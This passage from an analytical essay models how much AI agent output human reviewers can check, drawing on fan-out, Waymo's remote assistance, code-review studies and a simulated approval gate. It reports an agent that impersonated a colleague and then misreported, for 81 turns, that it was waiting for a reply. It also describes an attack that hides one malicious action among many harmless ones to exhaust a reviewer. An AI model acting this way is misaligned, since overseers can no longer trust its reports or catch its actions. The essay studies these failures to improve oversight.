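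Robotics researchers arrived at the same limit about two decades ago and named it fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines fan-out as the sum of neglect tolerance and interaction effort, divided by interaction effort. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction effort is roughly the time a person needs to deal with it. With u for neglect tolerance and h for interaction effort, fan-out is 1 + u/h.

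Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), found that neglect time, measured by letting a robot run until it got stuck, was much too optimistic. People could see a robot heading for a dead end and stepped in early, or did not trust it with a distant goal. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, the time a robot actually works after a command, and divided that by interaction time. For an agent that stands still during its review, this gives u/h, or nine in the example, which counts the running agents but not the one under review.

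To test the equation, the researchers had groups of eight people race for prizes, each steering simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than they could use. With the simplest robots, which stopped at the first obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 active at a time. With robots that could plan a way around nearby obstacles, the average rose to 5.1, and to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. The interaction effort was about the same for all types of robot, as expected with identical controls. This supports the equation only indirectly, because nobody can observe when a person is thinking about a particular robot, so the researchers had to calculate the effort from the equation itself.

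In another set of races, the effort per robot was not constant. When one type of robot moved more slowly, people kept more of them going, 4.4 instead of 1.6, but the calculated effort per robot was almost 40% higher. Olsen and Wood attributed this to the work of monitoring all the robots and recalling what each was doing. If approval time in the coding example rose by the same proportion, from five minutes to seven, one person could serve about seven agents instead of ten. So 1 + u/h overestimates how many agents one person can serve if someone measures h with a single agent and then adds more.

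Developers who supervise coding agents seem to run fewer than ten at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people with experience of running several sessions in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three. The most each person had run at once ranged from three to eight, except that one described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. Participants sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting on an unanswered question. The formula leaves out this delay because it assumes that a free reviewer notices a request immediately.

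The same researchers built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention and tested it with 16 developers. In short tasks, the developers completed 63% more tickets per unit of time and supervised one more agent at peak, but their sense of control did not improve significantly. One would expect these results if the dashboard shortens the time developers take to notice a request and switch to it, but not the time they take to judge what the agent has done.

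*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, has figures for far more users. In one week of June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once, while 29% of OpenAI's own staff had five or more working at once at some point. Staff at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, equal to three agents running around the clock. Nobody approves requests around the clock, so these agents must either run for hours between requests or not stop for approval at all. The low numbers outside the company are harder to interpret because they reflect how many agents people choose to run, and someone with one task needs only one agent.

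### When waiting becomes expensive

Waymo's driverless taxis show what can happen to an approval gate under strain. A car that is unsure what to do can ask a remote assistant and wait for a reply. According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at a time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. If the whole fleet were on the road and each request took a minute, the assistants could keep up only if each car drove for an average of at least 42 minutes between requests. Outsiders cannot compare this with the real interval. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their assistants step in.

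On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to the company's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m. and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark intersections, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended the service just before 6 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of these were related to dark signals.

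For many cars at once, u had dropped sharply. If u fell from 45 minutes to 4.5 in the coding example, one person could serve about two agents instead of ten. Setting the number of reviewers by the average u gives little protection when a single cause makes all the agents ask at the same time. This could happen to a group of coding agents if a shared server went down and each agent asked permission for a workaround.

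Waymo responded by reducing the number of confirmation requests. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's public account of the outage, says the company introduced the requests out of caution in its early days and was now refining them "to match our current scale". Cars now receive information about regional outages so that they can proceed more decisively. This change may well not reduce safety, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and information about a blackout reduces uncertainty. But fleet size is a different sort of reason to send fewer requests, because a larger fleet makes reviewers' time scarcer without making any intersection safer to cross.

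The same pressure would apply to a team with the twenty coding agents in the table, ten of which are waiting at any time. The team could hire a second reviewer. It could also let half of the requests through automatically, which would double u to 90 minutes and raise the limit for one person to 19 agents. A person would then check 50% of those actions instead of 100%, and the rest would be output that passes by, or output that waits if someone reads the log. Or the reviewer could approve each request in two and a half minutes instead of five. That would also raise the limit to 19, and the records would still list every action as approved by a person.

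## What counts as a check when reviewers hurry

The disc equation treats handling time as fixed, so it would count each of these hurried approvals as a full check. That assumption fit Holling's experiment, because his assistant could not put aside half a disc. But a reviewer can stop reading at any point and still approve, so how many items someone can check in a day depends on what counts as a check.

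### Opening, approving and finding the error

People use "review" to mean at least three things: opening an item, approving it, or understanding it well enough to find an error if there is one. Software can log opening and approval, but not understanding. An approval without comments could come from someone who studied the change for half an hour or from someone who read none of it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these meanings can differ. The researchers asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. They then traced how far participants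 got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome.

| What the participant did | Tasks | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the compulsory automatic check | 71 | 100% |
| Did at least one further check | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 37% |

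Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28, or 39%. Depending on how "reviewed" is defined, participants reviewed between 39% and 100% of the same work.

In one task the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero. In five of the 71 tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

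Asking reviewers how confident they were would not have helped much. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. Activity logs could be misleading, since participants who fixed the defect spent more of the task not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading. These figures come from short tasks with planted defects, and the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so there is little reason to expect 39% elsewhere.

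Reviewers also do some of their work before there is an item to open. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use coding agents begin overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning its task. The time between opening and approving a pull request doesn't include this earlier work.

The EU's AI Act requires more than an approval from the people who oversee a high-risk system. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, Article 14 requires that they be able to monitor the system and to detect and address anomalies. As adopted in 2024, the article also says they should be able to override the system and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It sets no minimum time for a decision. It covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so it does not apply to most code review.

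The EU postponed these rules in July 2026. They now apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A company that kept only a count of approvals could show that a person was involved, but not that the person could have detected anything.

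### Short checks against long ones

If a check means a chance of finding an error, its length matters. Suppose the chance that an error survives r minutes of reading is

m(r) = e^(−0.1r)

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a reviewer who spends r minutes checking an item has a probability of 1 − e^(−0.1r) of finding an error in it. Each extra minute then cuts the chance of missing the error by about a tenth, and seven minutes roughly halve it. Suppose also that switching to the next item takes two minutes, so the handling time is r + 2. If every item holds one error and another item is always waiting, the reviewer finds 60(1 − e^(−0.1r))/(r + 2) errors an hour.

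| Reading time | Items per hour | Chance of finding the error | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 5.7 minutes | 7.8 | 44% | 3.4 |
| 13 minutes | 4 | 73% | 2.9 |
| 20 minutes | 2.7 | 86% | 2.4 |
| 30 minutes | 1.9 | 95% | 1.8 |

The row for 13 minutes corresponds to the 15-minute check used so far. Reviewers find the most errors per hour by reading each item for only 5.7 minutes, even though they miss more than half of the errors in the items they read. After that point, a reviewer finds fewer errors in another minute on the same item than in an average minute, counting the time spent switching between items. Ecologists call this stopping rule the marginal value theorem and use it to predict when an animal should leave a patch of food it is depleting.

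Time spent waiting for an item has the same effect as switching time. In the disc equation, the best reading time is 22 minutes at six items a day, 14 minutes at 24 and nine minutes at 96. So even a reviewer who never tired and only wanted to find errors would read faster as volume grew, and handling time would not be constant. Their daily checks would approach about 47 instead of 24, but each check would find fewer errors.

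Counting checks exaggerates the benefit of this. Cutting the reading time from 13 minutes to 5.7 almost doubles the number of checks but raises the number of errors found by only about 16%. The quantity to watch is the share of all errors that the reviewer finds, which is

S × (1 − m(r))

when errors are spread evenly over the items. A high checked share, S, is worth little if m(r) is close to 1.

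This is easiest to see at an approval gate. Suppose a reviewer has six hours, must approve everything, and divides the time equally.

| Items approved per day | Reading time per item | Errors found | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20.5 minutes | 13.9 | 2.1 |
| 24 | 13 minutes | 17.5 | 6.5 |
| 46 | 5.8 minutes | 20.3 | 25.7 |
| 100 | 1.6 minutes | 14.8 | 85.2 |
| 150 | 24 seconds | 5.9 | 144.1 |

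If every approval counts as a check, the checked share is 100% in every row. The number of errors found rises until about 46 items, then falls because switching between items takes up too much of the day. A reviewer with 100 items would find more errors by reading 46 and ignoring the other 54.

### When hurrying fails

Hurrying is reasonable when errors are about equally serious, a quick look can reveal them, and some items would otherwise go unread. If there are only 16 items a day, hurrying gains nothing. A reviewer with six hours can read each one for 20 minutes and find 87% of the errors, whereas 5.7-minute checks would find 44% and leave most of the day free.

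The curve above also assumes that the first minute of reading is the most productive. That may be true for a misspelled variable, but probably not for a flaw in how two parts of a program interact. Suppose the reviewer needs ten minutes to understand a change before they can find an error, and the same curve applies afterwards. A reviewer who spends 5.7 minutes on each check then finds nothing, however many checks they make. The best reading time is about 22 minutes, at which the reviewer finds 1.7 errors an hour.

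If an item can hold both kinds of error, hurrying is worse than it looks from the total. Reviewers would keep finding small mistakes in short checks, and the team might take this as evidence that its review was working.

Quick looks seem to work badly on logs of long agent runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically appeared about 18% of the way through a run, and the visible symptom followed after a median of another 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample contains no successful runs, so the results don't show how often such faults occur.

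One of their examples shows the difficulty for a human reader. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who skimmed the end of the log would see an agent waiting for a slow colleague, and would have to go back to the start to find out why no reply was coming.

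### Errors that return as work

An error that escapes review may also come back to the same team. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, built a queueing model around this possibility. In their model an AI system drafts something at almost no human cost, and a reviewer spends a time r checking it. The chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

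Here p₀ is the chance of an error with no review, p∞ is the part of that chance that no amount of review can remove, and κ measures the reviewer's skill at verification. The risk falls faster when the reviewer is more skilled, but each extra minute of review removes less of it than the one before. The curve above is the case where κ = 0.1 per minute, p∞ = 0 and every item contains an error before review.

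When an error escapes, correcting it takes a further amount of human time. If this rework averages μ, the total attention that a draft needs is on average

r + p(r)μ

Hurrying reduces review time but increases rework. Suppose one item in five contains an error, the reviewer has the same skill and switching time as before, and each missed error takes the team four hours to repair. With 5.7 minutes of reading, each item takes an average of 35 minutes of the team's time, including 27 minutes of rework. With about 16 minutes of reading, the average falls to its minimum of 28 minutes. The reading time that finds the most errors per hour is therefore much too short for a team that has to repair what it misses. If repairing a missed error took 50 minutes or less, the team would save time by not reviewing at all. These figures include only the team's time and ignore harm to anyone else.

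Rework also makes the workload irregular, which lengthens queues. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of drafts need rework, some of it extensive, which raises the average to 0.85 hours. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait before work starts of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for AI-assisted work, even though the average task takes less time with AI.

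When more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, the AI-assisted wait becomes shorter than the manual wait. At 0.9 per hour, the manual wait is nearly five hours and the AI-assisted wait is just over three, because the manual team is so close to its limit that any saving in average time shortens the wait a great deal. At 1.1 per hour, the manual team cannot keep up, and at least 61% of tasks would have to go through AI to stop the backlog from growing. AI can relieve the team only if review and expected rework together take less time than doing the task by hand, which is much harder to achieve than producing a draft quickly.

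Bartolucci and Vivo point out that a company can easily misjudge this. If customers, auditors or another team have to deal with the errors that reviewers miss, the first team's records will make AI assistance look cheaper than it is.

### Why a busy reviewer checks fewer items, and less deeply

So far every item has had the same reading time. Bartolucci and Vivo next let reviewers choose. After a glance at a draft, the reviewer estimates the probability π that it contains an error. Reviewing costs θ per unit of time, because other tasks have to wait, and an escaped error costs K. The reviewer then picks r to make the total expected cost as small as possible:

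θr + Kπe^(−κr)

Another minute is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected loss than the delay it causes. The best review time is therefore

r = (1/κ) ln(κKπ/θ)

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. It is zero for any draft whose risk is below the threshold θ/(κK), so the reviewer passes those drafts without a check.

The reviewer skips drafts whose risk is below the threshold and reads riskier ones only until their remaining risk falls to that threshold. A busier queue raises θ, which raises the threshold, so reviewers check fewer drafts and leave more risk in the ones they do check.

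The queue determines θ, since an extra minute of review delays everything behind it, and the delay is worse when the team is near its limit. But how much people review also affects how near the limit they are, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for a value of θ at which the two are consistent. In their illustration, risky drafts become more common while the number of arriving tasks stays the same. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, and the review time for a draft with a 50% chance of containing an error falls from 46 minutes to 13, if the model's unit of time is an hour.

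Each reviewer is making the best use of scarce time, without bias or laziness, given the consequences they take into account. Whether the result is good for anyone else depends on K. A reviewer judged by how many tickets they close may behave as if K were small, and under the same formula they would then pass nearly everything.

These results are theoretical, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not fit the model to data. They note that a heavier load plausibly raises the threshold, but that this is "not automatic" because average review and rework times also change. They also assume that escaped errors take the same amount of work to repair however long the review was. If careful reviewers catch the worst errors first, the errors they miss would take less work to repair, and rework would add less to the queue.

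### A reviewer who tires

Fatigue is a different problem from hurry, since a tired reviewer can miss an error even with plenty of time. Emre Turan's simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* adds it to the approval gate. Turan took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The gate's software, which Turan calls the guard, escalates every action with a risk score above a cut-off to a reviewer. (The "reviewers" who agreed only moderately about these actions were personas played by a language model, not people.)

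The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, which Turan calls capacity. With a capacity of 25, reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it never recovers. A dangerous action gets through if the guard fails to escalate it or if the reviewer approves it by mistake.

With this capacity, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated everything. That share was lowest, at 42%, when the guard escalated 64% of actions. With a capacity of 50, the best escalation rate was 72%, which let through 22% of dangerous actions, compared with 39% when the guard escalated everything. Escalating less lets more dangerous actions past the guard, but in these cases the reviewer's better condition more than made up for it.

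This hump, with safety highest somewhere in the middle, follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Turan says so and describes the result, which is not a measurement of people, as a reason to do a human study. If a reviewer's reliability stayed constant, there would be no such optimum, because every escalation of a dangerous action would be another chance to stop it. The formula also omits the mistakes real reviewers make when fresh and their recovery after a break.

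The approval table above has a similar hump without any fatigue, caused only by the time it takes to switch between items. So if a company's reviewers caught fewer errors after it began escalating more items, that would not prove they were tired. They might just have less time for each item, in which case rest breaks would not help.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. This resembles the swamping described earlier, except that the harmless actions tire the reviewer instead of keeping them busy. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, sending 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker sent about 100 harmless actions. A more selective guard delays such an attack but cannot prevent it, because the attacker can send more.

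### Trusting the agent too much

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the silent defects, even though they had no queue of work waiting and could move on whenever they were satisfied. Lack of time is not the obvious explanation, and several of their comments suggest automation bias. One participant said of the tests and the compulsory check that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to check its own code or to write the tests, which gave them something to run but left them unsure what it covered.

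Some participants took the tasks lightly; one said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more in serious work. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. People who find a defect then need time to fix it, so this difference does not show that five more minutes would have revealed the other defects. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

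A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In some of the study's tasks, the agent's code failed the automatic checks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after such a failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people.

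If the pattern is real, better agents could weaken human checks. The fewer errors an agent makes, the longer reviewers go without a reminder that it can be wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* cites earlier research on automation which found that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. In the formulas above, κ would then fall as p₀ falls. The total number of escaped errors could still go down, because the agent makes fewer, but by less than its improvement would suggest. Hiring more reviewers relieves hurry and fatigue but would do little about misplaced trust.

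### Patent examiners with less time

The best evidence on what happens when people have less time per item comes from patents. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, analyzed more than a million applications to the US Patent Office. The office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade. From the lowest grade studied to the highest, the time per application falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 in artificial intelligence, and from 19.7 to 10.2 in compound tools, one of the simplest fields.

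Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through these promotions. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners do not simply receive better ones. As the examiners' time per application fell by about half, their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the estimation method. They searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application as obvious, a rejection that takes a lot of work to justify.

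Several results count against the idea that examiners grant more patents because experience makes them better at recognising good applications. Their grant rates jumped at promotions but tended to fall the longer they stayed in the same grade. After the promotions, the inventions they approved were less likely to obtain patents in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. The two highest promotions could make examiners more lenient by giving them more authority to sign decisions alone, but grant rates also rose at the lower promotions, where that authority doesn't change.

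Frakes and Wasserman attribute the direction of the effect to a legal rule. An examiner who cannot state a reason for rejecting an application has to grant it, so running out of time leads to more approvals instead of random mistakes in both directions. Reviewers of AI output are often in a similar position, because explaining what is wrong with a pull request takes work and approving it takes one click. A team could reverse the default and reject whatever a reviewer didn't have time to understand, but the unread items would then pile up in the queue where everyone could see them.

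## What happened to human review when AI output grew

Promotion gave patent examiners about half as much time for each application. Reviewers of AI-written code face similar pressure because they have far more to read in the same working hours. The most detailed record of how they responded comes from one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026.

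### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for coding tools and didn't cap anyone's use. He and colleagues chose the company as a near-ideal setting for large gains, so its reviewers were probably under more pressure than most.

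The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month from January to April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so total volume rose by a factor of 3.1. The share of pull requests the company attributes to AI went from almost nothing to about 90%. The number of developers who reviewed grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

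Developers don't seem to have cut their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The amount of code to read therefore grew faster than the number of pull requests. Developers also did not work much longer hours to handle the extra code. They were active on about 15 days a month, up from 14, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of recorded events.

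As AI output grew, pull requests received a different kind of review. He and colleagues call a human review substantive if the reviewer wrote a comment, and silent if the reviewer approved without writing anything.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
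| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

In absolute numbers, there were 310 pull requests after for every 100 before. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

These figures imply that the number of pull requests per reviewer rose by about 8% for those with substantive review and doubled for those with silent approval. Individual reviewers' records show a similar pattern. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Almost all of the extra reviews were approvals with no record of what the reviewer had looked at.

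Delays rose and then partly fell. Among pull requests with substantive review, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then came down further, because fewer of them went through substantive review. The backlog would have kept growing if every pull request had waited for a comment, but some could be merged without one.

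### Fitting the curve to two points

These figures allow a rough test of the disc equation. Here a check means a substantive review, and we assume that a = 1, so a free reviewer would comment on any pull request. The checked share is then 1/(1 + hN). A starting share of 39% gives hN = 1.56. Doubling the load raises hN to 3.13 and lowers the predicted share to 1/4.13, or 24%.

The alternative is a fixed ceiling on reviews, the formula that applies when output waits to be reviewed. If reviewers were already doing as many substantive reviews as they could, doubling the load would halve the share of output that gets one, to 19.5%. The observed share was 21%, between the two predictions.

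| What counts as a check | Starting share | Disc equation | Fixed ceiling | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39% | 24% | 19.5% | 21% |
| Substantive review of merged pull requests, from its peak | 48% | 32% | 24% | 21% |
| Any human review | 89% | 80% | 44.5% | 68% |

The second row is included because the starting dates may not match. The volume baseline is January to April 2025, but He and colleagues give no date for the 39%, and the prediction needs both numbers to come from the same months. They also report that, among merged pull requests, substantive review peaked at about 48% before the mandate. With that peak as the baseline, both formulas predict more substantive review than there was. A peak is higher than the normal level, so the first row is probably more accurate, but its close fit depends on a baseline whose exact dates are unknown.

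The prediction also depends on setting a = 1. If reviewers with nothing else to do would still comment on only half of all pull requests, perhaps because the other half are trivial, then a = 0.5 and the disc equation predicts a fall from 39% to 32%. Setting a to 1 gives the largest drop the equation can produce from a doubled load, to 24%, and the actual drop was slightly larger, to 21%. A fixed amount of substantive review per person fits these numbers better, though the difference between 21% and 24% is too small to be strong evidence.

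Handling time probably changed too, since pull requests got longer. The disc equation gives the observed 21% if each substantive review took 20% longer than before, and the fixed ceiling gives it if each took 7% less time. If handling time had grown in proportion to the median number of lines, the disc equation would give 16% and the fixed ceiling 11%, both well below 21%. Reviewers who commented must therefore have gone through lines faster, whether because AI-written lines are easier to read or because they read them less carefully.

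The disc equation predicts that 80% of pull requests would get some human review, but the share fell to 68%. The likely reason is that late in the study the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so fewer of them needed a person. In the equation, this lowers the pick-up share, a. Reducing a from 1 to 0.82 reproduces the 68%, and it would lower the predicted share of substantive review by only about one point, to 23%.

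### Three comments a month is not a physical limit

The typical reviewer seems to have had time for more reviews, like the developer described earlier who does two after lunch however many come in. If a substantive review took an hour, the median reviewer's three would take three hours a month. The company-wide average was higher. Multiplying pull requests per developer by the share with comments gives about eight a month per developer before and nine after, but He and colleagues note that a small number of very active reviewers pull up the averages. Those few may well have reached the limit of what they could review.

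The company's records are consistent with a fixed amount of careful review, but they don't show what limits it. The limit could come from handling time plus everything else in the working day, from habit, or from the company counting merged pull requests and not comments. Faster tools for reading code would raise a limit set by handling time but might not raise one set by habit.

Comments are also an imperfect measure of checking, since a reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, while another may comment only to correct a spelling mistake. If AI-written code has fewer of the small flaws that prompt comments, reviewers would comment less even if they read as closely as before. That could explain part of the fall in the commented share, but it does little to explain the growing number of pull requests that no person reviewed.

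Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, and Holling needed trials at many densities to show the levelling off. The company has monthly records on volume and review, so it could plot the share of output each reviewer comments on against that reviewer's load and see whether the share is smallest for those with the heaviest queues. The data would still differ from Holling's, because managers and reviewers kept changing how they worked as the load grew, while Holling's assistant did the same thing all day.

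### Comments per line in open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, up to June 2026, code output rose and the number of human review comments per line of code fell. The rate was far lower still for automated accounts, through which fleets of agents submit code. Measuring comments per line accounts for the size of each change, whereas counting pull requests treats a change of 35 lines and one of 61 as the same amount of work.

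Either formula would predict a decline in comments per line. If the people on a project write about the same number of comments each month, comments per line fall in inverse proportion to the amount of code. However, the same decline would occur without anyone reading less if a model used thirty lines where a person would have used ten. The gap between automated and ordinary accounts could also come from routine changes that need little discussion. The measurement is most useful as a sign that the pattern extends beyond one company with an unusual target.

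Bodkin and colleagues also collect statements from people who build AI systems, some of which describe something more drastic than thin review. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These remarks are anecdotes, but they concern the author of a change as much as its reviewer. When we use pull-request records to study review, we assume that at least the person who submitted the code understood it. If that is no longer true, nobody may have read a change that was approved without comment. The paper therefore proposes audits that question the people responsible.

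### Hundreds of firms with a smaller increase

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, give a rather different account of how reviewers respond. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. They compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, assuming that early adopters would have developed much like late adopters and firms that never adopted if they had not had the tools.

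Their August 2026 version covers 718 firms. After adopting coding agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. Finished work, measured by issues resolved in the task tracker Jira, rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

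A version from November has data up to August 2026 on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main results:

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
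| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

The estimate for resolved issues is now slightly above the upper limit in the August version, so these numbers are still changing as the data grow. But the gap between code written and work finished appears in both versions.

Comments per change went up at the typical firm in this sample. Woodruff, who had argued two days earlier that most teams respond to a surge in code by letting review become "a rubber stamp", withdrew the claim after reading the paper. At the company with the mandate, however, the share of pull requests with any comment nearly halved.

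The two results are compatible because the loads differed. Review labour at these firms rose 43.4% while pull requests rose 35.7%, which is about 6% more labour per pull request if the average effects can simply be divided. Volume per unit of reviewing time therefore hardly changed, and the disc equation predicts no drop in the checked share. At the company with the mandate, the load per reviewer doubled. If the typical firm had not increased its review labour, a fixed ceiling on how much reviewers can check would have cut its checked share to 74% of the starting level.

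This is the closest thing in the data to what Holling called a numerical response, the growth in predators when prey is plentiful. It came from managers and developers who shifted time from coding to review. Their knowledge of the code partly limits how much more they can review, since 82.8% of reviews came from someone already familiar with the code. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, describes the extreme case of a junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed. Only one senior colleague on the project could approve changes, and that colleague got to the junior's work about once a week.

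The November version also simulates the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%. Five-year simulations of this industry aren't reliable forecasts, but the difference shows how much money a firm might expect to gain from faster approval. Woodruff worries that firms will get that money by approving output automatically, which would look the same on a dashboard as reading faster.

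These firms may not be typical. As Woodruff points out, companies that pay to analyse their engineering teams may be more orderly than others. The study also averages the effect of adopting agents over firms where some people use them heavily and others barely at all. A firm in which every developer's output triples would fall outside most of the study's data.

### From seventeen times the code to a third more releases

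Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, trace the same loss through later stages. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This avoids comparing adopters with people who were also using AI undetected.

For developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the increases shrank at almost every step towards a finished product. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times the earlier level, commits (saved sets of changes) to 2.8 times, pull requests to 2.5 times, projects worked on to 1.5 times, and releases to 1.3 times. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not increase.

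Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to stages that still need human work, such as reviewing pull requests. They summarise this effect with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra AI output would add nothing without more human effort, and at high values it could replace that effort.

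This number has an exact counterpart in the formulas for review. The disc equation can be written as 1/f = 1/(aN) + h, which adds the reciprocals of the supply of items and the ceiling. A wider family of curves raises each term to a power p:

(1/f)^p = (1/(aN))^p + h^p

Economists call this a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, here equal to 1/(1 + p). The disc equation is the case p = 1, where the elasticity is 0.5. As p grows, the elasticity approaches zero and f approaches the smaller of the supply and the ceiling, which is the formula for a queue. An elasticity of 0.25 means p = 3, which lies between the disc equation and the queue.

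For the reviewer who can check at most 24 items a day and receives 24, the disc equation gives 12 checks a day and the queue gives 24. Setting p = 3 gives 19, about what the reviewer would manage if three items could wait. For the company with the mandate, p = 3 predicts that substantive review falls from 39% to 20%, again close to the observed 21%.

The agreement is suggestive at best. The elasticity describes how much software comes out of each stage, and human effort in that model includes testing, deciding what to build and preparing a release, as well as review. Many public GitHub projects have only one developer, so nobody else reviews the code. Still, all the curves in the family flatten in the same way, and on each one even an unlimited supply of AI code would raise final output by only a finite amount.

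### More code or worse drafts

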